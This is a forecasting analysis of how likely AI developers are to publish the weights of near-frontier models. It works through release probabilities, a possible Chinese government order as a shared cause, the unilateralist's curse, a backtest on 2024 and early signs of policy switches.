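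The lists contain few developers, so a small difference in index score or timing can change the rates. On 1 September the six-month threshold was 156.2, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and xAI missed it by less than a tenth of a point. In December, Moonshot missed the three-month list by two days, and including it would make the three-month rate one in five. The six-month list might also include xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba, whose Qwen4-Max came out on 16 November. Depending on which of them belong, the six-month rate is between 25% and 45%.

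The September scores also settle some doubtful cases. Google's Gemma 4 scored 142.4 in April 2026, two points below the best model of a year earlier, so Google doesn't count as a releaser even at the one-year bar. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.2, below the six-month bar of 158.6 when its open version came out. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra missed the one-year bar by four points, scoring lower on the ECI than its results elsewhere suggested it would.

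The pattern is similar for training compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models, from twelve developers, as trained with at least 10^25 operations. Four of those developers (Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and, later, xAI) have released the weights of a listed model. Only Anthropic and xAI had a listed model above 10^26 operations, and neither has released that model's weights.

These rates apply to a capability threshold that rises with the frontier. The number of developers that can reach any fixed level of capability keeps growing. OpenAI was the only developer to have reached an ECI score of 150 when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but ten had reached it by September 2026. Moonshot had published the weights of a model at that level, Kimi K2.6, by April 2026. Epoch AI projected about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A forecaster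 interested in one particular capability should therefore expect someone to eventually release the weights of a model that has it, even if the first developers to reach it keep their weights private.

### The formulas

Give each capable developer a probability p of releasing within the period. The expected number of releasers is the sum of these probabilities:

expected releasers = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

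This holds whether or not the developers influence one another. The chance of at least one release is harder, because it depends on how the decisions are related. If they are independent, the chance that nobody releases is the product of the chances that each developer doesn't, so:

chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 developers can train a certain model.

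| Group | Developers | Chance that each releases | Expected releasers | Chance that nobody in the group releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmly closed | 8 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 85% |
| Usually closed | 6 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 53% |
| Usually open | 6 | 0.70 | 4.20 | 0.07% |
| All | 20 | | 4.96 | 0.03% |

About five of the 20 developers would release their weights, and the chance that at least one would is 99.97%. Fourteen are each unlikely to publish anything, but that makes almost no difference to the result.

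### Decisions with a shared cause

Suppose the six usually open developers all work under one government, which might order them to keep their weights private. If it does, each one's chance of releasing falls to 0.02. The expected number of releasers then drops to 0.88, and the chance that at least one developer releases drops to 60%.

A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of such an order should work out both cases and then average them:

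0.7 × 99.97% + 0.3 × 60% ≈ 88%

Averaging the release probabilities across the two scenarios first is misleading. It gives each of the six developers a probability of 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.496, and the independence formula then gives a 98% chance that at least one releases.

| Assumption | Expected releasers | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No order | 4.96 | 99.97% |
| The government stops all six | 0.88 | 60% |
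| A 30% chance of the order | 3.74 | 88% |
| The same 30%, treated as six separate risks | 3.74 | 99% |

The last two rows have the same expected number of releasers, so checking that number would not reveal the mistake. But the shortcut puts the chance of no release at about 0.7% when it is 12%, because it treats the six developers' choices as independent when a single decision could stop all six from releasing.

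A release can be likely even when only a few developers are likely to release. Two independent developers, each with a 70% chance of releasing, give a 91% chance of at least one release. Shared causes matter more than the number of developers that can train the model. Adding ten firmly closed developers to the example raises the chance of a release only from 88% to 90%. Raising the chance of the order from 30% to 50% instead lowers the chance of a release from 88% to 80%.

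The chance of a release also depends on which governments the likely releasers work under. If three of the six worked under one government and three under another, and each government independently had a 30% chance of stopping its own three, the chance of at least one release would be 96%. Amazon's release of Ergo therefore matters more to a forecast than the model's rank suggests, because the Chinese government cannot stop Amazon from releasing models.

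If the order comes, the result depends mainly on the six usually closed developers. The 60% figure would be 33% if each had a 0.02 probability of release, and 80% if each had a 0.20 probability. Forecasters can easily neglect this group because it hardly affects the answer while the open developers are free to publish.

### An estimate for the coming year

The same method works for the actual developers. The probabilities below are judgements based on their records, and a reasonable person could halve or double several of them. Each is the chance that, within the next twelve months, the developer will have a model that passes the six-month bar and choose to publish it, assuming that Beijing continues to allow releases.

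| Developer | Probability | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | 0.70 | Two of its open flagships passed in 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 0.45 | Publishes reliably, but its models are close to the line |
| Z.ai | 0.35 | Publishes reliably, but is further behind |
| Alibaba | 0.35 | Published one flagship and then kept the next one closed |
| Amazon | 0.35 | One release, which passed by about a week |
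| Meta | 0.15 | Publishes older models, which tend to miss the bar |
| OpenAI, Google and xAI | 0.03 each | Keep all their strongest current models closed |
| Anthropic | 0.01 | Has never published weights |

The expected number of developers that would release their weights is 2.45, and the chance that at least one would is about 97% if their decisions are independent. If Beijing stopped the four Chinese developers, reducing each one's probability of release to 0.02, that chance would fall to 54%. Amazon would account for most of the remaining chance. If Amazon's probability were also only 0.05, the chance would be 33%.

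It is unclear how likely such an order is. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing hasn't settled the balance between openness and control. Xi Jinping's July call to encourage open source, which people quoted as decisive, was followed in the same speech by a point about keeping AI secure and controllable. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off open models but isn't doing so now. The October draft supports this reading, since it promises automatic licensing for open-source exports. But officials are also collecting the information they would need to be stricter, by requiring companies to register exports while the rules are still a draft. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export catalogue.

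A 15% chance that Beijing blocks frontier releases for most of the year seems reasonable. That lowers the chance of at least one release to about 90% and the expected number of developers that release to 2.2. Leaving out MiniMax, Thinking Machines and Nvidia makes both figures slightly too low. A shortage of chips or better defences against distillation could lower both, because either could leave all four Chinese developers more than six months behind even if Beijing doesn't intervene.

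At a three-month bar, the estimate would rest almost entirely on Moonshot, and the chance of at least one release would be much lower.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if no developer strongly wants to publish, a large group may contain one that mistakenly decides to. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the related winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

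In their model, N agents each consider an action whose true value to the world is V. Nobody knows V. Each agent estimates it with a random error, and acts if its estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, an agent wrongly goes ahead with a harmful action with probability:

p = 1 − F(−V)

If each of N agents independently has the same probability p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is then about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty.

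Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. They could pool their information, vote, or each demand a higher estimate before going ahead. In an example where the true value is as likely to be positive as negative, the best threshold for that estimate rises from 0.54 standard deviations with two agents to 1 with four. As a historical case, they cite American microbiologists' 1974 agreement to pause recombinant DNA research, which held until attendees at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines the following February.

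The model fits one part of a release decision well, judging whether an AI system is safe enough to publish. Developers run different tests and set their own standards for passing. If ten developers had equally dangerous systems and each would publish if its own tests came out well, the one with the most reassuring results would publish first, and those results could be wrong.

The model fits the commercial part badly because it assumes that agents differ only by random errors, so any of them could be the one that acts. Real developers differ because they have different businesses, and the same ones release weights repeatedly. Adding another developer therefore raises the chance of a release a lot if it resembles Moonshot, which releases its weights, but hardly at all if it resembles Anthropic, which refuses to.

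Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the errors are independent and that the action has the same value whoever takes it. But AI developers share governments and chip suppliers, and they respond to each other's releases, as Alibaba seems to have done after Kimi K3. A release also matters more when it comes from the leader than from a developer a year behind. The proposed remedy is limited too, because a company that publishes because it expects to profit has no reason to stop when someone points out that it may have overestimated the benefit to the world.

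The model also has a reversed form, in which any one agent can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. An agreement to keep weights private is an example, because each additional capable developer could refuse to join. The number of capable developers therefore matters more to someone negotiating such an agreement than to someone forecasting releases.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, since dissenters who acted alone were behind a lot of progress. They answer that people may remember the successes better, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on their concession. The disagreement is about whether developers should publish, so an estimate of whether they will doesn't need to resolve it.

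### Testing the method on 2024

Applying the method to an earlier date tests it against what happened next. At the end of 2024, the one-year bar was still 126.2, the ECI score GPT-4 reached in March 2023, and nine developers had scored above it. The table applies the twelve-month rule to these nine.

| Developer | Best score by end of 2024 | Releaser then? | Releaser on 3 December 2026? | Changes in between |
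| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 142.7 | No | No | Counted for a year after gpt-oss, from August 2025 |
| Google | 135.2 | No | No | Counted for a year after Gemma 3, from March 2025 |
| Anthropic | 134.3 | No | No | None |
| DeepSeek | 133.1 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Microsoft | 131.0 | Yes | No longer near the frontier | Left the list |
| xAI | 130.8 | No | No | None |
| Alibaba | 129.1 | Yes | Yes | None |
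| Meta | 129.0 | Yes | Yes | Didn't count from April to October 2026 |
| Mistral | 128.8 | Yes | Probably no longer near the frontier | Probably left the list |

A forecast that no developer would change whether it releases weights would have been right about all seven that stayed near the frontier. That result doesn't show the three switches towards release and three away from it that OpenAI, Google and Meta made. If checked in July 2026, the same forecast would have been wrong about Meta and about OpenAI, whose release of gpt-oss still counted then.

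Google's two switches weren't changes in policy. It released a smaller model related to Gemini throughout, and that model met the threshold in 2025 but not in 2024 or 2026. That leaves four real switches, all by OpenAI and Meta, in about thirteen developer-years, or roughly 0.3 per developer per year. This supports giving probabilities near 0 or 1 to developers with consistent records, such as Anthropic, and more moderate ones to developers that have changed their policy before.

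Counting only flagship models changes the result to one switch towards releasing weights and two away from it. Meta's flagship was open at the end of 2024 and closed at the end of 2026. Alibaba's was closed on both dates but open for about three months in between, from the release of Qwen3.8-Max until that of Qwen4-Max. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Qwen4-Max as available only through an API.

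The method predicted the number of releasers much better than it predicted which developers they would be. It gave five releasers, and there were seven in December 2026, but only three of the seven had been on the 2024 list. The other four, Moonshot, Z.ai, Amazon and Thinking Machines, include both developers that clearly pass at six months.

Three of these newcomers kept their main models closed in 2024. Moonshot's first Kimi was closed, and Z.ai sold access to GLM-4-Plus without publishing its weights. Amazon hadn't published any weights before Ergo, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). A longer list in 2024 would have included more developers but predicted the wrong policy for these three. An estimate for 2027 should leave room for a developer not on the current list to release weights, and shouldn't assume that a developer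 below the bar will keep its current policy if it catches up.

The test also favors the method because it uses scores that Epoch AI calculated later and a rule chosen with knowledge of these cases, neither of which a forecaster had in December 2024.

### Early signs of a switch

Some writers saw signs in 2026 that open developers were about to stop releasing weights. Alderson pointed to stricter licences and launches on APIs, while Interconnects pointed to revenue-sharing terms and unreleased base models. The table compares these signs with what the developers did next.

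| Sign | Developer then published | Developer then withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch through an API or app first | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4, Inkling 2 Small | Muse Spark, ERNIE 5.0, and Qwen4-Max so far |
| Longer release lag | Moonshot, after 11 and 12 days | xAI, after four months and then a year |
| Licence that charges large hosts | Moonshot, after Kimi K3 | Alibaba, after Qwen3.8-Max, so far |
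| No base model | Too little evidence by developer | Too little evidence by developer |

An API-first launch is by itself weak evidence that a developer will withhold the weights. On 20 July 2026, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quoted the UK's AI Security Institute as planning to test Kimi K3 once its weights were public, and they came out a week later. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 about three weeks after the preview, although it had raised $3.3 billion in September (*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, 2026), which could have made it more cautious about giving the model away.

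A better sign is whether the developer gives a date for releasing the weights. Moonshot, Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines all kept promises in 2026 to publish them within weeks of launch. Meta said only that it hoped to open future versions of Muse Spark, and Baidu isn't known to have given a date for ERNIE 5.0. Alibaba could still publish Qwen4-Max within the six-month limit, but it hasn't given a date, which is a bad sign.

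A delay of months between launching a model and releasing its weights is evidence that a developer may stop releasing them. xAI's delays reached months before it apparently stopped. Moonshot's delays of less than two weeks are too short to mean much. Even same-day release doesn't guarantee that a developer will continue, since Meta released Llama 4's weights the day it launched and then kept its next flagship closed.

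Licences that charge hosts could be a sign that a developer will keep releasing weights or that it will stop. Interconnects describes them as experiments in paying for open models near the frontier, so a developer that earns enough from them has less reason to stop releasing weights. The revenue from these licences is therefore more informative than their terms. UA.News reports that paid use of OpenRouter, measured in tokens, grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending grew only 7.6-fold because the average price fell by 83%. These figures include closed models, but they suggest that a popular open model may still earn its developer little.

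A base model is a model before its developer trains it to reason and follow instructions. Competitors can build their own models from it, so a developer might stop releasing base models before it stops releasing finished ones. Interconnects says that fewer developers now release base models. That decline has continued through a year in which Moonshot, Alibaba and Amazon released finished flagship models, so it hasn't yet been a useful warning that developers will stop releasing those too.

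The most important sign for the estimate would come from Beijing, where a policy change could affect four developers at once. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported the ministry's meetings with AI companies on 8 July, and the draft export rules followed 100 days later. Alibaba and Z.ai both published flagships before the draft appeared, so although the meetings gave good warning of the rules, they were a poor guide to what the companies would do in the following weeks. If the final rules drop automatic licensing for open weights, the estimated probabilities for all four Chinese developers should fall together.
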